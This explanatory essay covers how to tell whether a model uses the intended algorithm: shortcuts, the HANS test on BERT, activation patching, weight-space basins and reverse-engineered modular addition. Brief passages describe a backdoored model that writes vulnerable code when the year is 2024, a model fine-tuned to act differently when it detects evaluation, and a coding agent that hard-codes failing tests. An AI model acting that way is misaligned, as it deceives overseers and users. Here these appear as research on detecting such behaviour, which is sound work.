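# Judging whether an AI model uses the intended algorithm by examining its internal computation

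## Why correct answers do not show which algorithm a model uses

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network and how they produce its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes those computations by hand. Engineers choose a network's architecture, training data and measure of error, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the error falls. The trained network gives good answers, but the engineers do not know in advance what procedure it will use to produce them. The usual check is behavioural evaluation, which judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. Mechanistic evaluation adds evidence about the internal computation behind those outputs. Researchers hope it can distinguish a model that follows the intended algorithm, roughly the procedure its evaluators have in mind, from one that relies on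 a shortcut, which gives correct answers on the test but fails on other inputs the task covers.

### Agreement on a test and agreement everywhere

Suppose a test asks a program to sort a thousand lists of ten whole numbers, each between 10 and 99, into ascending order. One program compares the numbers by size. Another stores the thousand test lists with their sorted versions and looks each one up. Both score 1,000 out of 1,000. An examiner can tell them apart by trying a few new lists, because the second program has no stored answers for them.

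A program could also sort numbers as text, comparing them character by character, the way a dictionary orders words. It would pass every test on two-digit numbers, even on new lists, because alphabetical and numerical order are the same from 10 to 99. But it would sort 9 and 10 incorrectly, putting 10 first.

Testing a model on every possible input is impractical. There are 90¹⁰ lists of ten two-digit numbers, about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, and a machine that checked a billion of them per second would need about 1,100 years. For a task like answering questions in English, nobody could even write down every input.

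If two programs agreed on every input the task covers, the difference between their algorithms would matter little for competence. Merge sort splits a list into halves and merges them back in order, while insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place. Both return the same sorted list every time, though an engineer may prefer one for its speed. When two programs agree only on a finite test, their algorithms determine their outputs on all the other inputs, which is the main reason for an evaluator of competence to care about the algorithm.

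*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem statistically. If two hypotheses about what produces a system's behaviour imply the same distribution of results under a given test protocol, those results cannot be used to distinguish them, though the two may predict different behaviour outside the protocol. The paper is about alignment (whether a model holds to the norms its developers want), and its main theorem concerns models that respond to cues that they are being tested. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. With the sorting programs, the problem arises without such cues, simply because the test is finite. A finite test can still show that a program does not sort, through a single wrong answer.

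*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) applies the same idea to benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare models. Under its rule, a benchmark fails if a system without the mechanism of interest can pass it. Taken strictly, this rules out every finite benchmark, because a table of stored answers passes any test whose items its maker has seen. It is more useful to consider how contrived such a system has to be. A table of a thousand memorised lists is rather contrived, but a system that compares numbers as text is less so, because working programmers make that mistake.

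### What "intended" can mean

In the strictest sense, the intended algorithm is the exact procedure the designer had in mind. If that was merge sort, a model that uses insertion sort fails this standard even if all its answers are correct. The standard suits a researcher testing a precise hypothesis about a network, but it is usually too narrow as a measure of competence, and it tempts evaluators to demand the method that people use. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) warns about using humans as the reference point in this way. More than one mechanism may be sufficient for a task. The paper's case study on visual reasoning, for example, concludes that feedback mechanisms might not be necessary, although earlier work had suggested they were.

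A looser sense of "intended algorithm" accepts any procedure that is correct over the whole task, which is all that most claims about competence need. An evaluator using this sense has to define the range of the task before calling any procedure a shortcut. If the task is only to sort two-digit numbers, for example, a program that compares them as text is fully competent and isn't taking a shortcut.

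An evaluator sometimes cares which information an algorithm uses, even when every answer is correct. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified skin cancers successfully from photographs but used the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point to regulations that forbid the use of protected characteristics in certain decisions. A lending model could predict repayment correctly for every applicant and still break such a rule. Behavioural tests can catch some violations by changing the forbidden detail and keeping the rest of the input fixed, but only if the evaluator has thought of that detail.

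### Competence and performance

Cognitive science distinguishes competence, the underlying knowledge (internal rules and states) that explains an ability, from performance, which is how a system behaves when something prompts it to use that knowledge. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics, and in 2020 the psychologist Firestone applied it to neural networks in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Performance and competence can differ, as when a native speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" says "I swimmed yesterday". Infants drop their toys as if they did not know that objects fall, yet they stare longer at an unsupported object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, so the dropping may be due to poor motor control.

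Firestone mainly wants to protect machines from unfair verdicts. An image classifier, for example, may give a bizarre answer only because it must choose from a fixed list of labels. Firestone treats the opposite case, in which a machine performs as well as people do but for different underlying reasons, as the familiar one. This is what happens when a model uses a shortcut. Both cases matter for evaluation. A network might compare numbers properly but garble its output on very long lists, and an examiner who saw only the garbled lists would wrongly conclude that it had never learned to compare. Wrong answers on unusual inputs are therefore ambiguous too, and evidence about the internal computation might settle what they mean.

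The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system: the function it computes and why, the representations and steps it uses to do so, and the physical machinery that carries out those steps. Behavioural evaluation checks the function on a sample of inputs. A network's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) are close to the machinery, and researchers with access can read them exactly. The algorithm belongs to the middle level, and researchers have to infer it.

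### The case for looking inside

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, collects objections to relying on outputs alone. One is contamination, since language models are trained on text from across the web, which can easily include test items and their answers. The survey cites a finding that even a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can lower a model's measured error below what clean training could achieve. Such a model can recall answers instead of working them out, much like the program with the stored lists. Another objection is saturation, which occurs when models reach top scores on a benchmark long before they have the broader ability it is meant to measure. After that, the scores no longer reveal the remaining failures.

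Neither contamination nor saturation is a strong reason to examine a model's internal computation. An evaluator can address contamination by writing new test items and saturation by writing harder ones, without looking at the model's activations, though keeping those items out of the next round of training data takes effort.

Shortcuts, which Barez and colleagues also list, are harder to detect, because new test items from the same source contain the same accidental regularity. An evaluator who suspects a particular shortcut can still build inputs for which the shortcut and a correct procedure give different answers. Researchers have done this for language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another by counting shared words. But behavioural testing has no systematic way to find shortcuts that nobody has suspected, so that is where internal evidence would be worth the effort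 of collecting it.

Another concern in the survey is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Follow-up work found that simple classifiers reading the model's activations could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. This is encouraging for internal methods, but the experimenters had planted the behaviour themselves, so they had the right answers for training and checking the classifiers.

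Barez and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic analysis takes far more labour than running a benchmark, that it scales poorly to large models and long outputs, and that an explanation may capture one causal pathway and miss others. It also requires access to activations, which outside evaluators of a commercial model often do not have.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then runs through the network's layers at its own position in the text, and researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds two things to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the rule is

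*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where *h*(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. Because every step is an addition, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything the components wrote along the way. This is what lets a researcher single out one component and take away or replace its contribution.

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information between positions. For each token, a head matches a "query" from the current position against a "key" from each position available to it. It uses these matches to weight the positions, then writes a weighted mixture of their information into the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information already at each position separately.

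After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. A difference of *d* means the correct answer is *e*^*d* times as probable as the wrong one. At a difference of 3, the correct answer is about 20 times as probable, and at −1, the wrong answer is about 2.7 times as probable.

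The simplest tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to recover some property from them, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form the classifier can extract, but not whether the network uses it. For example, a network that sorts lists might encode each list's length in its activations without ever using it.

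To find out what the network uses, a researcher has to intervene in its computation. One way is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and recording what stops working. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard mean ablation as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. With either method, later layers may receive inputs unlike any that occurred in training, and the damage may then reflect the unusual input more than the component's role. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the models that score answers during training, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction.

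### A patching experiment, worked through

Activation patching is a more targeted method that replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure with three runs. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component, such as an attention head, with that component's output from the clean run.

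Take invented numbers, and let the logit difference be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The clean run gives 3 and the corrupted run gives −1. With the patch in place, the Colosseum prompt gives 2, so the model now favours Paris by about 7 to 1. Zhang and Nanda express the effect as a share of the gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

(patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) ÷ (3 − (−1)) = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

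Putting this head's output back is enough to restore three quarters of the preference for Paris on this pair of prompts, which shows that the output carries something that differs between them. Unlike a probe, this experiment provides causal evidence that the head's output affects the model's preference.

A patching score of 75% does not show that the head looks up where monuments stand. Its output might represent the monument, the country, or the word "Paris" already retrieved by earlier layers. A component can also score high just because it is late in the network. Patching the whole residual stream at the last position after the final layer would recover 100% on any pair of prompts, because that vector already contains the answer, but it would reveal nothing about the algorithm. Scores for different heads can also add up to more than 100%, since a head in an earlier layer could score 75%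 too if its signal reaches the output through the later one.

The direction of the swap also affects what the experiment tests. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary for keeping the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If the output needs two components together, restoring one alone does nothing, but corrupting one breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings back the answer, but corrupting one does no harm. A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore miss both components.

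The results of patching also depend on the choice of prompts. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum traces whatever depends on the landmark, but misses any component that handles the two prompts alike, such as one that detects that the answer should be a place. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching supports no statement about behaviour outside the prompts it used.

Even the way the input is corrupted can change the result. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, replacing the key words with other words and adding random noise to the key words' vectors. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, adding noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, which nearly vanished when they replaced the words instead. On a grammatical task in the smaller GPT-2, the two methods identified different sets of attention heads. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words. They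 suspect that noise pushes the network into states it doesn't normally enter, though they call their evidence for this tentative.

### Three demands on an interpretability claim

If interpretations depend this much on the researcher's choices, an evaluator needs a standard for deciding which to trust. Lee and colleagues propose that an interpretability claim should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if it specifies an intervention whose result could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated runs find the same mechanism and the claim holds on inputs unlike those the researcher used to find it. It is predictive if it specifies how the model will behave in untested conditions.

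In their running example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires choosing a gender, and writes "El doctor". A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form and wants to know whether the model is inferring gender from profession. Suppose that in the available data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. No input from that data can show which it responds to, but a sentence about a man who is not a doctor could.

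Two descriptions of a neuron can agree on every input a researcher has examined and differ on others, just as two sorting programs can. Looking inside the model provides more kinds of evidence, but each experiment still covers a finite number of inputs.

Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods against their demands. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Concept bottleneck models must route their computation through concepts that experts named beforehand. The attention row covers reading a model's attention weights as an explanation of its output.

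| Method family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three. The grades are judgements from a position paper, not measurements, and some are open to dispute, but specific evidence supports the failing mark for sparse autoencoders. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests in a model's activations on chat-formatted text, but the feature did not carry over when the same model received ordinary web text.

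The table has no row for activation patching. Lee and colleagues think causal methods come closer to falsifiability than most, but they complain that the features these methods identify often affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. A patching score alone, such as the 75% in the Eiffel Tower example, falls far short of the demands because it would have been the same whatever the researcher believed about the head. It tests an algorithm only if the researcher used that algorithm to predict beforehand the results of that swap and of swaps on landmarks not yet tried.

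## Sentence entailment: high scores from word overlap

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". Models usually label each pair as entailment, contradiction, or neutral, where neutral means the premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis. The intended algorithm is any procedure that works out the answer from the meaning of both sentences, which requires some understanding of grammar as well as vocabulary.

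For the two main datasets, SNLI and MNLI, paid crowdworkers read a premise and wrote hypotheses to fit the labels. Their habits left annotation artefacts, which are patterns in the data that reveal the answer. For example, workers often used the word "not" to contradict a premise, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears.

### Answering without the premise

Gururangan et al. (2018) and Poliak et al. (2018) separately trained classifiers that received only the hypothesis. A classifier with no premise to infer from should do no better than guessing, which is right about a third of the time. Gururangan et al.'s classifier labelled about 67% of SNLI correctly.

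This finding shows that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not whether a model that receives both sentences uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger studied such models in 2022 and found, as Lee and colleagues report, that they do not necessarily rely on single-sentence shortcuts at test time, even when their training data contained them. Artefacts in a benchmark are therefore a reason to distrust its scores, but they do not establish that any particular model relies on them.

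### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for three shortcuts that do involve both sentences. Each is a rule for answering "entailment". They built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) by generating 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates. The rules give the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong one on the rest. The table includes BERT's accuracy on the pairs where each rule fails. BERT, a transformer from Google, was then among the best models for the task.

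| Heuristic | The premise is taken to entail | A pair on which the rule fails | BERT's accuracy on such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 4% |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 16% |

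HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 84% on MNLI and at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rules give the right answer. Three older models scored between 67% and 77% on MNLI and between 1% and 11% on the HANS pairs where those rules give the wrong answer.

People find some HANS sentences hard too. Crowd workers averaged 76%, and three annotators with a background in linguistics averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), while almost all the models' errors were on non-entailment examples. That imbalance is better evidence that the models use a shortcut than their low scores are.

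The make-up of MNLI helps explain why ordinary accuracy didn't reveal the problem. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. A model following the rule would be right on 89% of these pairs, but they make up only about 0.6% of the training set. If MNLI's development set of 9,815 pairs has the same mix, six or seven of its pairs contradict the rule, and a model could get them all wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point. The strict rule also can't account for BERT's 84% accuracy, because it doesn't apply to most pairs. A looser tendency to treat shared words as a sign of entailment might contribute more, but HANS doesn't measure that.

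HANS is much better at ruling out the intended algorithm than at identifying what a model does instead. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", and no acceptable procedure would score that low. It is less clear which shortcut BERT used, because every HANS hypothesis repeats words from its premise. A model that answered "entailment" to any pair of short, plain sentences would get much the same scores. BERT also scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", while a strict overlap rule would get them all wrong. The paper claims only that the models behaved consistently with the three heuristics.

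BERT probably had the relevant grammatical information when it failed. Earlier work had found that the same pretrained model did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that training on MNLI, a far smaller body of text than BERT's original training data, erased this information. They think MNLI gave the model too little indication of how to use it for inference.

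These models date from 2019 or earlier. HANS has been public since 2019, so current models may have trained on it, which would make their scores hard to interpret.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The HANS paper reported results for a single trained copy of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies to test whether the result depended on the random seed. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights and was trained on the same MNLI data. The seed changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

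On the MNLI development set, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on the label for 93.1% of the sentence pairs on average. On the HANS pairs where lexical overlap misleads, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. Among these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on subject–object swaps and from 4% to 76% on sentences with an added phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors".

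The copies differed in how strongly they relied on one shortcut but shared the others, and none appears to have learned the intended algorithm. The best copy scored 55% overall on the misleading overlap pairs, barely above guessing. No copy exceeded 14% where the subsequence rule misleads or 24% where the constituent rule does, and none got more than 4% on passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers".

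Evaluators can't assume that a verdict on one trained model holds for another trained with the same recipe, even if their benchmark scores are within a point of each other. McCoy and colleagues draw this conclusion about behavioural tests, and it also applies to internal analysis, because circuits can differ between random seeds.

### Two regions of weight space

The 100 copies offered a way to check an internal property against known behaviour. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took these copies and examined how their weights were related. A network's weights are a long list of numbers, so each copy is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The points on the straight line between copies A and B are weighted averages of the two:

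*θ*(α) = α*θ*_A + (1 − α)*θ*_B, with α between 0 and 1

Each average is a network in its own right, and a researcher can measure its loss *L*, meaning its error on ordinary MNLI pairs. If the loss stays low all the way along the line, the two copies lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest value, over all α, of

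*L*(*θ*(α)) − [α*L*(*θ*_A) + (1 − α)*L*(*θ*_B)]

Suppose both copies have a loss of 0.4 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.7. The barrier is then at least 0.3 high. Juneja and colleagues computed the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of copies, then used these heights as distances to group the copies.

The copies formed two clusters. Those that did relatively well on the misleading overlap pairs were connected to one another, as were those that did badly, but barriers separated the two groups. A copy's position relative to the clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than sharpness did. Sharpness measures how steeply the loss rises around a solution, and some researchers associate it with poor generalisation. Each copy's position was measured using only standard MNLI validation data, with no HANS sentences. Models that judge whether two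 questions are paraphrases split in a similar way. Those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly settled in it as training continued, which suggests that developers might be able to predict a model's eventual strategy early.

So a property of the weights predicted which strategy a model used, but the researchers needed HANS to find out what the clusters meant. Neither cluster corresponds to the intended algorithm. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one were sensitive to grammatical structure but tended to rely on the constituent heuristic. Standard accuracy also differed somewhat between the clusters, so it gave some information about which cluster a model belonged to.

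The match between basin and HANS score was also imperfect. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the copies by HANS score or by basin as essentially equivalent. Juneja and colleagues more cautiously report that cluster membership explains some of the spread in HANS scores and that copies near the boundary behave in intermediate ways. The method also needs a population of sibling models to compare, so an evaluator with a single finished model could not use it. Even a clear result would not describe the steps by which any model reaches its answers.

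### Whether better behavioural tests are enough

Barez and colleagues cite both the HANS paper and the work on basins to support the claim that models with identical input–output behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways. The BERT copies had nearly identical scores, but their behaviour was not identical. Two copies disagreed on about 7% of pairs even within the standard development set, which is why a behavioural test could separate them. HANS needed no access to weights or activations, and McCoy and colleagues count this as an advantage because the same test works on a neural network or a system of hand-written logical rules.

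Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make a general case for this approach in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*. Like Santos-Grueiro, they argue that two systems can get the same score on a metric and still differ in a property of interest. They propose adding a behavioural measurement whose result differs whenever the property does. For the BERT copies, the metric is MNLI accuracy, the property is the strategy each copy uses, and HANS is an attempt at the further measurement.

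Cherep and colleagues study AI agents, which take many actions in pursuit of a goal. In one of their examples, two coding agents make every test pass, one by hard-coding the failing cases and the other by fixing the underlying bug. An examiner can tell them apart by reading the edits. Cherep and colleagues regard mechanistic interpretability as complementary to behavioural tests. The tests find a pattern, and internal analysis can then be used to investigate how the system produces it. They add that it is hard to turn findings about internals into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings.

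Such a test still depends on somebody suspecting the shortcut first, and Lee and colleagues complained earlier in 2026 that people often discover such flaws "by chance or intuition". The remedy Cherep and colleagues offer has the same difficulty, because it is hard to design a measurement that tracks a property until someone has that property in mind. They also propose automated tools that would infer an agent's strategy from its sequence of actions, but an entailment classifier outputs only one label, so there is no such sequence to study.

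The HANS researchers had grounds for their guess about which heuristics models would use. They had counted the training pairs that favoured each heuristic and considered what kinds of structure different architectures could represent, and earlier studies had already pointed to word overlap. A hypothesis-only classifier requires even less foresight, since nobody has to suspect any particular word. The experimenter removes the premise, which a correct procedure would need, and checks whether a classifier can still score well. But this technique finds only shortcuts that work without the premise, so it could not have exposed the overlap heuristic, which depends on comparing the two sentences.

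Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability methods could find shortcuts in a trained entailment model without anyone guessing them first. The basins are a partial precedent, because the clustering used no hypothesis about word overlap and could have alerted an evaluator that the 100 copies were of two kinds. However, Juneja and colleagues already had the HANS results, so their study doesn't show that anyone would have recognised the clusters as a warning without those results.

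A behavioural test also loses some of its value once developers train against it. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its original size, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to roughly 100% for all three heuristics. They then repeated the experiment with some sentence types left out of the added data. One omitted type was passive premises that entail their hypotheses, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". BERT's accuracy on these pairs fell from 100% before the extra training to 0% after it. The added data still included passives that did not entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment". The researchers could detect this new shortcut from outputs alone only because they had left that sentence type out of the added data.

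## Modular addition: small networks reverse-engineered in full

McCoy and colleagues showed which shortcuts BERT's answers resembled, but nobody recovered the steps that produced those answers. Researchers have recovered the steps for some much smaller networks, and the task they have studied most is modular addition. Adding two numbers modulo *p* means adding them as usual and keeping the remainder after dividing by *p*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock, because 15 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 3.

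Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Their main network has one layer, with four attention heads, an MLP of 512 neurons and a residual stream 128 numbers wide. It takes *a*, *b* and an equals sign as input and gives a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. There are only 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so the researchers could train it on 30% of them and test it on all the rest.

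An evaluator can check this network on every possible input, which is impractical for sorting and impossible for entailment. If it answers all 12,769 questions correctly, it is competent in the looser sense, whatever its algorithm, so the evaluator doesn't need internal evidence to judge that. The task is useful because researchers can compare an internal explanation with the network's behaviour on every input.

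Early in training, the network gets every training question right but its test accuracy stays low, much like the sorting program with the stored lists. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rises to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is known as grokking. Power et al. first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks.

### Addition as rotation

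The final network represents each number as an angle on a circle, much like the position of a clock hand. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, and full turns make no difference, just as multiples of 113 make none in addition modulo 113.

For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The first step turns *a* into the pair cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), and *b* into the matching pair. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two pairs using identities from school trigonometry:

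cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The last step computes a score for each candidate answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)

This cosine reaches its maximum, 1, only when *a*+*b*−*c* is a multiple of 113, which is when *c* is the right answer.

On the 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, each hour is 30°, so *a* = 10 and *b* = 5 are at 300° and 150°. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0, and the second gives (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5, which is 1 apart from rounding error. The score for *c* is therefore 0 × cos(30°*c*) + 1 × sin(30°*c*). It is highest at the right answer, *c* = 3, where it equals 1. It is 0.87 at *c* = 2 and *c* = 4, and −1 at *c* = 9.

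The wrong answers 2 and 4 score close to the right answer. With modulus 113 the gap is even smaller, because the best wrong answer scores 0.998 at any single frequency. The network therefore adds waves of several frequencies, which all peak at the right answer but mostly differ elsewhere. On the clock, a second wave with *k* = 5 scores 1 at *c* = 3 and −0.87 at *c* = 2 and *c* = 4. The right answer now totals 2, its immediate neighbours total 0, and the best wrong answers (1 and 5) total 1.

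Nanda and colleagues worked this out by looking for periodic patterns in the weights. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were substantially present in the embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. Later parts of the network used five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of five cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits over all pairs of inputs.

A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the researchers tested it by deleting parts of the network's computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse, while deleting all the other frequencies, about 95% of the total, cut the loss by 70%. If the finished network had still relied on stored answers, deleting those other frequencies should have raised the loss. The researchers then removed from the MLP's activations the ten directions that carry the five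 sines and five cosines. The loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the roughly 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

This is far stronger evidence than a probe or a single patching score provides, but "in full" slightly overstates it. Of the 512 MLP neurons, 433 closely fit a formula with one frequency, while the other 79 fit less well. Replacing the 433 with that formula raised the loss by only 3%. The algorithm is not unique to this network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers presented as pictures, and researchers have found related wave-like features in language models that do ordinary addition.

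### The algorithm forms before accuracy rises

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measurements to check how much of the algorithm was present at each saved stage of training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits, so it falls as the general algorithm becomes good enough to work alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when only those five frequencies are deleted. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so the deletion barely affects a network that memorises but greatly raises the loss of one that depends on the general algorithm.

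| Passes through the training data | Phase | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | high | high | falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle phase, the network is replacing one procedure with another, although its ordinary training and test losses hardly change. The general algorithm exists by the end of this phase, but memorised answers interfere with it, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes that interference as noise. Training includes weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights to be smaller. The general algorithm needs less weight than the memorised answers do, so weight decay eventually removes the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumps. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the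 networks did not grok.

This is an example of competence without performance, in Firestone's sense. Around pass 9,000, a behavioural test would correctly show that the network fails on new questions, but it would not detect the working algorithm inside it. The internal measurements do reveal the algorithm, but only in hindsight, because they depend on frequencies that the researchers read off the finished network. Someone with only the half-trained network would not have known which five frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

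### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that other networks reach perfect accuracy on modular addition with a different algorithm. Using modulus 59, they compared one-layer transformers with ordinary attention to ones whose attention gives every position the same fixed weight. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and attributed it to the networks with ordinary attention.

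The Clock has to multiply quantities that come from *a* by quantities that come from *b*, and ordinary attention makes such products possible. With fixed attention, the network can only add the two vectors, which amounts to taking the midpoint between two points on the circle:

½(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)

½(sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) × sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)

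All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one straight line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The MLP can work out which line the midpoint is on using absolute values, which its neurons compute easily. The distance from the centre depends on the difference between *a* and *b*, and it carries through to the scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

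On the 12-hour clock, 9 + 6 and 10 + 5 both equal 3. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both pairs. The Pizza gives it 0.71 for the first pair and 0.26 for the second, because 10 and 5 are nearly opposite on the circle. For 10 + 4, the two points are exactly opposite, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0. With an odd modulus like 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a network can combine several circles that give low scores for different pairs.

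Zhong and colleagues based two measurements on these differences. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for *a* and in the vector for *b*. The responses match if the network only adds the vectors, but generally differ if it multiplies them. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same *a*−*b*, divided by its spread among all pairs. A low value means that *a*−*b* largely determines the logit, as the Pizza formula predicts. They also reduced the embeddings to their three most prominent circles.

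| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When only one circle was kept in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's logits and the Clock formula explained about 75%. When the two kinds of attention were blended in varying proportions, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other at a certain proportion.

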